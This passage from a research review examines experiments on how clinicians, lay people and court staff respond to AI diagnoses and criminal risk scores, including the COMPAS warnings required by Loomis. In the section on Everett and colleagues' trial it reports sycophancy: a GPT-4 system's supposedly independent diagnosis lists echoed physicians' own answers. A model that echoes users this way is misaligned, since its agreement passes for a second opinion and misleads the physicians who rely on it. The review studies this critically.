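| List of five | 65% for the first answer, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. Radiologists who saw it scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. When the explanation was right but the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed the list's first answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the single diagnosis. All three groups rated the AI about equally helpful, so a hospital that asked its radiologists which format helped most would probably not have found the difference in accuracy.

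Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete. They cite research in which people using fault trees, which are diagrams of a failure's possible causes, overlooked causes that the diagrams omitted. A radiologist given five diagnoses may stop looking for a sixth, but one who finds a flaw in a chain of reasoning is still free to consider others.

This account is plausible for cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but it does not explain why radiologists chose the first answer over the others. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven cases. In three of these, the right diagnosis was second on the list, so a radiologist who believed the list was complete could still have chosen it.

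The wording of the lists may be part of the explanation. One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and tumors in her liver. The right diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4's list never mentioned melanoma. It put metastatic carcinoma first, labeled "Best Fit", and gave reasons against each of the four alternatives. It gave no reasons against metastatic carcinoma, so a reader who wanted to test that diagnosis, as Miller recommends, would have found no help in the list.

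Radiologists who saw the step-by-step format followed GPT-4's wrong advice about 30% of the time, as did those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues credit the step-by-step format with helping radiologists notice errors. The step-by-step group received correct advice more often than the single-diagnosis group and was somewhat more likely to follow it, particularly when a correct diagnosis came with a faulty explanation (94.0% compared with 81.2%).

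The experiment's main weakness is that asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers. Its step-by-step diagnosis was right in 16 cases, but the first diagnosis on its list was right in only 13. Radiologists may have done better with the step-by-step reasoning simply because the advice was more often correct. The two formats also produced errors in different cases, so the rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice may partly reflect how convincing each mistake was.

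The researchers also looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists got 77.6% of these cases right without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, which no longer did best. Spitzer and colleagues respond that this check excludes the cases in which the AI's support made the most difference. The percentages suggest that only eight cases remained, and most were evidently easy. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favored step-by-step reasoning. But that adjustment doesn't account for some of GPT-4's mistakes being more obvious than others.

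A hospital choosing among these three versions of GPT-4 would have good reason to pick step-by-step reasoning, since more accurate advice is useful whatever the reason for the improvement. A designer deciding how to present a given diagnosis would learn much less from the experiment. A better test would keep GPT-4's diagnosis the same and change only the presentation. The best format may also depend on the model. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list could work well with a more accurate model, whose first answer would seldom mislead anyone.

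### Explanations beside the original evidence

All these formats rely on the model to select or summarize the evidence. A tool can also let reviewers read the original documents. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people, recruited online, who had no special training in fact-checking. Each considered eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents on which the judgment was based, and had five minutes to accept it or choose to "do more research".

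One group saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict. A third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed passages that conflicted with each other or with the claim. For the windmill claim, which the AI judged false with only 31% certainty, this explanation listed one passage that had increased the certainty and two that had reduced it. Showing reviewers the passages that reduced the certainty comes close to arguing against the verdict.

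| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdict, whether that verdict was right or wrong. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. Participants who read either type of explanation were less likely to open every document, perhaps because a summary seemed enough.

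Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. They also accepted 63% of the AI's high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones. The researchers had chosen claims on which the AI was equally likely to be wrong at either level, so the certainty percentage did not help show which verdicts to accept, though participants could not have known this.

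Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to judge the AI's output well. Participants did distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, and much better than participants in the eardrum study did. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. The documents were also short and one click away, whereas a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages.

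The response options also make the results hard to apply to courts and clinics. Participants who suspected that a verdict was wrong did not have to decide what was true, and they could ask for more research without consequence. A physician who orders another scan may delay treatment, and a judge who postpones a decision may keep a defendant in jail longer.

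## Experiments on when the reviewer sees the tool's answer

A recommendation can reach the reviewer before or after they have formed their own view of the case. Most of the experiments described so far used the same order for everyone, so they cannot show whether the order matters. There are three main options:

| Sequence | What the reviewer's first answer is based on | What the tool's answer is based on |
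|---|---|---|
| Tool first | The case and the tool's answer | The case |
| Reviewer first | The case | The case, and sometimes the reviewer's answer |
| Independent answers, then a comparison | The case | The case |

Even when the reviewer goes first, the output of a risk score or an image classifier is usually independent of the reviewer's opinion, because the software has no place to enter it. A chatbot's answer may not be independent, because any opinion a physician types into the conversation becomes part of the model's input.

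### Arguments for and against answering first

The main argument for having the reviewer answer first is that it should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Answering first also makes disagreement visible. If a judge sees a score and then agrees with it, nobody, perhaps including the judge, can tell whether the judge would have reached the same view alone. If hospitals recorded physicians' first answers, they could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance from ordinary work, at least where the right diagnosis later becomes known.

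Patients may also prefer that the physician assess the case first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a medical consultation were averse to diagnostic AI, except when the physician made an independent assessment before looking at its output. Their willingness to follow the physician's advice varied less.

Answering before seeing the tool's answer takes time, and people may become attached to what they have written. They can also still be misled. In Hedman and colleagues' eardrum study and the pretrial experiment that Noti and Chen analyzed, all participants answered first, but many of their good answers got worse after they saw bad advice.

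*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) examined whether physicians stick to their first answers. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, describing chest pain, and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4 and could then revise. The advice was a prepared response for the first two questions and came through a live chat for the other two. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

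Many physicians were willing to change a recorded answer. But the researchers randomized only which actor each physician saw. All of the physicians answered before getting advice, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from a second look, or whether they would have followed the advice more often if they had seen it first. GPT-4 also had the advantage of a written note about a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, which the physicians had to spot in an image. Goh and colleagues think this made little difference, because the patient's risk category was the same without the abnormality.

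The first question shows how comparing answers can fail. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two to three days. When the researchers tried the case again in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes also recommended the stress test. In those cases, most physicians would have seen ChatGPT give the same wrong answer as theirs, so no disagreement would have prompted them to reconsider.

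### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customized with long instructions.

Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers. For both groups, the system was designed to produce a table that listed each diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the model or both had proposed it, and gave the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the model. Graders who did not know the source of each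 answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the next steps.

| Answers | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone (first answers of the group that answered first) | 146 | 75% |
| The same physicians after seeing the AI's answer | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The difference of about 3 points between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

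The evidence that the AI helped is stronger for the group that saw its answer first. Their 85% can be compared with the 75% that a separate, randomly assigned group scored unaided, although people may put less effort into a first answer when they know they can revise it. The second group's rise from 75% to 82% compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's answer, so it includes any gain from taking a second look.

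The AI also outscored the unaided physicians by about 12 points, which favored showing its answer first, because people usually gain by moving toward the answer of a tool that is much better than they are. Having physicians answer first should help mainly when the tool is wrong, and the researchers planted no errors. Even so, among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the AI's answer in 12 cases (8%) and rose in 52 (36%).

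It is also unclear how much the comparison table contributed. In an earlier trial by the same team using the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the better result in the new trial. But no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4, and the participants had more experience with such tools. About 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The system also failed to show the joint analysis in 10% of the cases in which physicians answered first.

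In both groups, at least 95% of physicians said they would use the tool in their daily work, so their opinions would not help a hospital choose when to show the tool's answer.

### When the model sees the clinician's opinion

The physicians' and the model's answers were not independent in either group. In one group, the physicians saw the model's answer before giving their own, and in the other, the model was given the physicians' answers first. To keep those answers from influencing the model, the researchers instructed it to analyze each case before considering the physician's input, but the person running the sessions noticed signs that this had not worked.

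Everett and colleagues therefore examined a random sample of 58 cases. The model had seen the physician's answer in half of them and not in the other half. They checked how often the model's supposedly independent list of five diagnoses included all three of the physician's. This happened in 48% of cases when the model had seen the physician's answer and 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, the sample covered only two of the six patients, and another language model judged which phrases matched. But the difference in diagnoses is far too large to be plausibly due to chance in sampling.

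The tendency of language models to agree with their users is called sycophancy. Everett and colleagues cite research that links it to training on human ratings, because people may rate agreement and flattery more highly.

Sycophancy makes agreement less informative, as copying did in the example of two pretrial tools. A physician who sees that the model proposed the same diagnosis may take this as a second opinion when the model has only repeated the physician's answer. Sycophancy also leaves less room for new ideas, because a five-diagnosis list that includes all three of the physician's diagnoses can add only two. This may be one reason physicians who answered first did worse on next steps, though the trial did not test that explanation.

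Telling the model to ignore the physician's opinion is a weak safeguard. It is safer to send the model only the case, save its answer, and then show it the physician's answer for comparison. The model could still favor the physician when comparing the two, so the software might also hide who proposed each diagnosis until the comparison is finished.

### Skin diagnosis with four kinds of explanation

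In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the explanation and when participants saw the AI's answer. Nature Medicine published the paper in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI; this report uses the preprint. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer). In the other, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. The AI correctly identified 10 of the 12 moles and, on average, 9.5 of the 12 diseases.

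The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. All showed the AI's prediction and its confidence, and three added an explanation: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. In half of the eight groups, people answered first and then saw the AI's output. In the other groups, they saw it from the start, then reconsidered each answer with the output hidden.

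The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people who had already answered saw the AI's output. Physicians' accuracy is based only on the first diagnosis they listed.

| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
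| Language model's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Among lay people, the language model's reasons produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, so the reasons seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Clinicians did best on average with the prediction alone, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the 8-point gap between the prediction alone and the language model's reasons could be due to chance.

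Wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, however it was displayed. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. It may have, but these physicians were right only 11.5% of the time before seeing any advice, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without any change in score.

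Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion made little difference to final accuracy. Physicians who answered first were 2.0 points less accurate than those who saw the AI's suggestion first (95% confidence interval from 9.1 points less to 5.0 more), and lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate (from 1.7 less to 2.6 more). According to the preprint's abstract, however, showing the suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong.

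These two findings could both be true, because final accuracy combines images the AI got right with images it got wrong. Suppose seeing the AI's answer first lowered lay people's accuracy by 10 points on the two moles the AI got wrong and raised it by 2 points on the ten it got right. Their overall accuracy would not change.

The preprint does not compare the two orders on the wrong-advice images alone. Its closest evidence is the share of "deferential" participants, meaning those whose right answers were all on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who received the language model's reasons, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. After adjustment for differences between participants, the increase was 12 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 29. Among physicians who saw only the AI's prediction, the order made no difference to the share. Among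 lay people, the adjusted increase was 7 to 10 points, depending on the display. None of these increases was statistically significant by itself, but together they are better evidence than any one of them.

The measure also works poorly for physicians. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of images right would have about a 70% to 80% chance of being wrong on all two or three images that the AI got wrong, and could then count as deferential. Columbia DBMI's statement that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer is therefore stronger than the preprint's evidence supports. The abstract's claim of harm is plausible, but these results do not establish it.

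*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a more direct test, though on trainee teachers. The researcher randomly assigned 240 of them to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without any. Half of the recommendations were misleading, and judging first reduced susceptibility to them. Differences in difficulty between scenarios could not explain this result, because each scenario came with good advice for some participants and misleading advice for others. But those who judged first also went through a separate review stage, so the benefit may not come from the order alone.

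### Forced pauses and required reasons

Requiring reviewers to answer first is one example of cognitive forcing, which uses features that make people think before they accept advice. Other examples include a delay before the advice appears and a box where the reviewer must give a reason. Everett and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

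Without such prompting, clinicians may use a language model passively. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. They mostly used the model to look things up, scanned its response for something that confirmed their view and moved on. They engaged more deeply when they had to write a formal clinical note to a model acting as a specialist, perhaps because writing the note made them organize their own thoughts first. The study examined how clinicians worked and does not establish that their decisions improved.

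In experiments by Xu and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's output first then had to reconsider every answer after the output disappeared. Lay people's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.3). Physicians' accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but the interval, from −3.8 to 8.4, is too wide to rule out a useful gain or a loss. Reconsidering at this stage may come too late, since people can still remember the advice.

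People can also complete a required step without taking in its meaning, as clinicians seem to have done when they confirmed the "defers to you" message in Jabbour and colleagues' abstention experiment.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason only when they override the tool could increase over-reliance, because following the tool would be easier even when it is wrong. Requiring a reason in every case would remove that incentive but take more time. A good test would compare both rules with no requirement and measure how often reviewers rejected right advice as well as wrong advice.

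### What remains after counting time

Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI first and 688 seconds when they answered first. This 57-second difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the group that answered first, and excluding people from only one group makes the comparison less reliable. If the larger figure is right, a physician who used the tool for 20 patients a day would spend an extra half hour by answering first.

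Spending longer on each case therefore does not explain why physicians who saw the AI's answer first gave better final diagnoses and next steps. The benefit of having AI at all is harder to separate from the effect of extra time, because physicians who answered first improved after spending more time on the case, and the trial had no group that spent the same time rechecking its answers without AI. Goh and colleagues' trial also does not settle whether the benefit came from AI or from extra time. Rahdari and colleagues also describe a trial in which 92 physicians made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 but spent longer on each case.

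Xu and colleagues found no clear difference in final accuracy between the two orders, even after adjusting for decision time. This adjustment is imperfect because the order can affect how long people take. Neither their experiments nor Everett and colleagues' trial found that answering before seeing the tool's answer improved overall accuracy enough to justify the extra time.

The remaining reasons to have reviewers answer first are therefore that it records their independent judgment and may make them more resistant to wrong advice. These benefits could justify an extra minute when an error would be serious and hard to reverse. A tool can save some of that time by showing its answer only when it differs from the reviewer's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this design, but it gives the reviewer no warning when both answers are wrong in the same way.

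## Experiments on warnings and formats for criminal risk scores

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) requires written warnings with any COMPAS risk score in a presentence report, the background report on a defendant that a judge reads before sentencing. Researchers have since tested these warnings on lay people, but not on judges.

### The Loomis warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, and sentenced him to a total of six years in confinement followed by supervision.

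Loomis objected that he could not check a secret formula, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent, but limited how judges may use the score. They may consider it when deciding whether to divert a low-risk person from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision is safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

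This distinction is hard to apply because a judge who concludes, partly from the score, that supervision would be unsafe has few options besides prison. The chief justice wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it.

The report must list these limits and give five warnings:

- The developer treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
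- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
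- The developer intended COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted legal scholar Cecelia Klingele's argument that people who do not know a tool's limits are likely to misuse it. The court's opinion also quotes guidance from the state's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with a tool in about 10% of cases. But the warnings are the same on every report, so they would not help a judge identify those cases.

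The warnings also leave out most of what the opinion reports about disagreement among experts. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same agency found that it met the conventional standard for predicting general reoffending but not violence. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones, and the developer disputed the analysis. A judge who reads only that some studies "have raised questions" does not learn how large the reported problem is or that anyone disputes it.

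Loomis's judge had not seen the five warnings. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but people who have seen a score cannot easily know what they would have decided without it.

### Testing the warnings on lay people

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to consider fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also didn't make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

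A person's estimate of risk can change without changing their decision. For example, someone who grants bail whenever the risk is below 50% will grant it at both 25% and 35%. If a study had measured only perceived risk, the warnings would have appeared to work.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective. Plainer wording made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate machine predictions are. The court's warnings also did not change bail decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start, rather than after making a first decision without it. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes did not change the results either.

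Participants became clearly less likely to follow the advice only when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. But they rejected the advice more when it was closer to the truth, which is worse than being equally skeptical of all advice.

An earlier online experiment tested only the warning about minority offenders. Its 225 participants, divided into three equal groups, predicted whether each of 40 Florida defendants would reoffend. They were right 54.2% of the time without a score, 51.0% with a COMPAS score, and 53.5% with a score and the warning. Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference, and nobody mentioned the warning when asked how they had used the scores. But the warning was about errors that fall on one group, so whether participants made fewer of those errors would be a better measure than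 overall accuracy.

In a follow-up, the researchers lowered the scores by up to three points for one group and raised them by up to three for another. The groups' average risk ratings were 3.88 and 5.96, respectively, so the scores strongly influenced participants' judgments, even though accurate scores had not made people more accurate. Nobody in the follow-up saw a warning, so it is unclear whether one would have weakened this influence.

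### How far a score moves lay predictions

A warning about a score can change only the decisions that the score influences, which may be few. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 people to predict whether each of 50 Florida defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants answered, saw a simple model's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68%, and answered again.

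Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%) after seeing the model's, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. The effect was small partly because they had already agreed with the model 72% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 340 of 1,458 cases (23%). In the other 50 changes, they abandoned an answer that matched the model's. A warning that halved the influence of the advice would therefore alter fewer than 4% of answers, which helps explain why warnings have little effect on decisions.

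Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice predicting no new crime had more effect than advice predicting one, but their figures can support the opposite conclusion. The "new crime" advice reduced disagreements by 26%, and the "no new crime" advice reduced them by 18%. Participants had many more chances to switch toward leniency, because they disagreed with the "no new crime" advice 1,149 times and with the "new crime" advice 309 times.

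Participants also departed from the advice more often when the defendant's COMPAS score was near the middle of the scale, although they could not see that score. They may have recognized the uncertain cases from the facts. If judges can do this too, they would learn little from a note that a case is borderline.

In a second study, learning the outcome after every case did not make people follow the advice more. In a third, paying people for correct answers also had no detectable effect on how much they followed the advice, but paying them to agree with the model made them follow it more. Each group had only about 20 people, so the studies could have missed moderate effects of feedback or of paying for correct answers. Judges who expect more criticism for a mistake if they have ignored the score have a similar incentive to agree with it.

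Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), compared several ways of presenting a pretrial score. They asked 1,156 people online to estimate the chance that each of 40 released defendants had missed court or been rearrested. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy score |
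|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 |
| The risk score | 0.774 |
| The risk score, after making their own prediction | 0.782 |
| The risk score, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 |
| Risk score alone, with no human | 0.803 |

One other group saw an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the score, and another saw a form already filled in with the score. Both groups did better than people who saw no score, but not clearly better than people who saw the score in the ordinary way.

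Predicting first produced the best result, but the advantage over just seeing the score was small (p = 0.041). Much of that advantage also seems to have come from practice, with earlier defendants' scores teaching participants what typical risks look like. Their predictions already averaged 0.772 before they saw a given defendant's score, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw any scores.

These differences look less impressive when compared with giving the same estimate for every defendant. About 32% of the defendants in the sample had missed court or been rearrested, so a person who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.781. That is better than the people who saw the risk score in the ordinary way and nearly as good as those who predicted first. Much of the benefit of a risk score may therefore come from correcting people's idea of the average risk, which a court could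 do by printing the average.

Feedback probably hurt because each outcome was either a violation or no violation. After the first case, many people moved their estimates toward 0% or 100%, as if a good forecaster should have known the outcome. Feedback may have had a similar effect in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment with strong warnings.

None of the displays led people to rely more on the pretrial score when it was more accurate. In three of the five groups that saw the score, people relied on it less when it was closer to the outcome. Green and Chen treat this as a failure to judge the tool's quality, but nobody could have known the outcomes in advance. Most defendants had no violation, so low scores were usually closest to the outcome, and the pattern could arise if people resisted low scores more than high ones.

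A defendant's race also affected how people responded to the pretrial score. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people without a score, participants who saw it in the ordinary way moved about 50% of the way toward it for Black defendants and 12% for white ones. Among participants who made their own prediction before seeing the score, the gap was only 7 percentage points. This comparison is uncertain because Green and Chen measured the second group's movement from each person's own first answer. On a simpler measure, how far final estimates departed from the score, predicting first also reduced the difference between Black and white defendants, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

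### Judges and court staff

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), the experiment with the most judges, randomly assigned 340 judges with sentencing experience to read one of four versions of a case. The versions differed in whether the defendant was relatively affluent or relatively poor and whether risk assessment information was included, but the experiment did not test a warning or a format. The judges chose between probation, jail and prison.

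The same risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The paper suggests that poverty normally reduces the blame that judges assign for a past crime, but that risk information leads them to treat poverty as a sign of future crime. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, telling judges whether the score already takes poverty into account could stop some of them from counting it twice. The hypothetical case had no correct sentence, so the results show a disparity but not which decisions were mistaken.

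In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016) tested formats for risk scores on 200 people who worked in the courts of four counties, including 24 judges, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders and 73 probation officers. Each participant read summaries of six real cases, estimated the chance of rearrest within three years, saw a risk score, estimated again and then chose a sentence.

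Some participants saw only the total score, some also saw the factors that added points, and others saw all eight factors with the possible and actual points for each. A table or bar graph showed the rearrest rate for every possible score, with the offender's score highlighted.

| Case | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burglary | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
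| Second burglary | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| First theft | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Second theft | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| First drug case | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Second drug case | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

Participants changed 45% of their estimates. In the four cases where the change was statistically significant, the average estimate moved only 15% to 39% of the way toward the rearrest rate. Some caution was reasonable, because the summaries contained facts the score did not use, such as employment and mental health.

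The amount of detail had no clear effect on the estimates. Using a graph instead of a table changed them only for the two burglaries, raising perceived risk in one and lowering it in the other. Ruback and colleagues had about 33 people per format, so they could have missed real differences. Participants strongly preferred full detail, which they also found easiest to understand, and ranked the bare score lowest. The reasons to print all the factors are therefore that readers find full detail easier to understand and could catch a wrong entry, although it has not been shown to improve their estimates.

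The experiment provides little evidence about how risk scores affect sentences, because participants chose sentences only after seeing the score. Between 28% and 78% of participants would have sent the offender to prison, depending on the case, whereas the real courts had imprisoned all six offenders. Ruback and colleagues take this as a sign that risk scores do not necessarily make punishment harsher, but the comparison cannot support that conclusion without a group that chose sentences before seeing a score. The results also combine all the professions, so they do not show whether the 24 judges responded differently from the other participants.

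McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, studied risk labels in juvenile courts. Their 309 participants were mostly probation officers, and about 15% were judges or magistrates. Participants read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. A risk tool had rated him low, moderate, high or very high risk, and he later tested positive for marijuana while on probation. Participants estimated his chance of committing another crime within a year and said how likely they would be to order or recommend placing him outside his home.

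The label changed the estimates, which averaged 17% when it was low risk, 37% when it was moderate and 51% when it was high. The label had no clear direct effect on placement. However, participants put their chance of revoking his probation at only about 10%, which left little room for a low-risk label to make them more lenient. A more serious violation might have produced a different result.

People who gave higher estimates were more inclined to favor placement. McPhee and colleagues think labels affect decisions by changing these estimates, and they may be right. But the researchers randomized the labels, not the estimates, and people who are generally severe might both expect more crime and favor placement.

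### Labels, ratios and percentages

The averages in the juvenile study don't show how widely officials differed in interpreting the same label. Their estimates of the chance that a boy labeled low risk would commit a new crime ranged from 0% to 50%, so two officials could read "low" very differently without knowing it. Judges and magistrates also took the labels to mean less risk than their colleagues did. For an unspecified youth labeled moderate risk, they put the chance of a violent offense at 19% on average, compared with 26% among probation officers and other staff.

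McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people for failing simple checks on what they had read, including 123 who gave the wrong answer about the risk level on the label or skipped the question. This happened most often with the "very high" label, so the exclusions may have distorted the comparison between labels. Of the 33 participants who said their local reports gave a percentage, 18 worked in states whose tools provide none.

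Percentages would remove the ambiguity, but lay people often fail to use them. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* describes an experiment by Varela and colleagues with 211 people called for jury duty. They read about a sex offender with a score of either 1 or 6 on the Static-99R, a tool that predicts new sexual offenses. Each person saw the result in one of three formats:

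| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Low | High |
| Relative risk | Three-fourths the rate of the typical sex offender | 2.91 times the rate of the typical sex offender |
| Recidivism rate | 9.4% rearrested for a sexual offense within five years | 31.2% rearrested for a sexual offense within five years |

People rated the high scorer as clearly more dangerous than the low scorer only when they saw the category. Nearly 80% of those who read "three-fourths the rate" still said that the man was more likely to reoffend than other sex offenders. Prior beliefs probably outweighed the figures, since 95% of all participants expected him to commit another sexual offense within five years. Participants also considered a low score less important than a high one, which fits the weaker response to "no new crime" advice in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment.

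Each participant saw only one offender, which made the percentages harder to interpret than the verbal labels. The word "low" includes a comparison, but readers can't easily tell whether 9.4% is low without seeing another figure. Judges have other figures to compare with, because they see many reports and the Pennsylvania display also gave them the rates for all the other scores.

Labels can also hide uncertainty about the rate, which depends heavily on the choice of reference group. The 31.2% rate comes from a high-risk group, while the rate for the same score in a more routine group of offenders is 14.7%. An evaluator could call the man high risk in either case, and a juror who heard only the label would not know that the rates differ.

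Numbers may also do more than other formats to limit overestimates of risk. In *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard*, Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019) presented 103 former jurors with expert testimony that expressed a defendant's risk of violence in numbers, as a category or as a plan for managing it. Numbers produced the lowest ratings of risk. But all the groups overestimated it, with averages of about 40% to 62%, when the expert had put it at 17% over seven years and 31% over ten. In a second study, mostly of undergraduates, explanations intended to help people use the numbers did not eliminate the overestimation.

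A format that makes people respond strongly to a score may therefore not give them the most accurate idea of the risk. Showing a label with its percentage and the rates for other scores would supply what each format lacks alone, but the wording of the percentage would still matter. Ruback and colleagues cite research in which "1 in 10" seemed riskier than "10 percent", and "26 percent likely to be violent" led to more decisions to commit people than "74 percent likely to be nonviolent".

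### Intervals, rival tools and opposing experts

None of these experiments showed participants a confidence interval around a score, two risk tools that disagreed about the same defendant, or two experts who disagreed about the risk. The table lists what they did test, grouped by who took part.

| What the researchers tested | Judges only | Judges and other court staff | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
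| Risk information compared with none | Yes | Before and after only | Yes |
| General warnings about the tool | | | Yes |
| Different formats for the same score | | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence interval | | | |
| Conflicting tools | | | |
| Opposing experts | | | |

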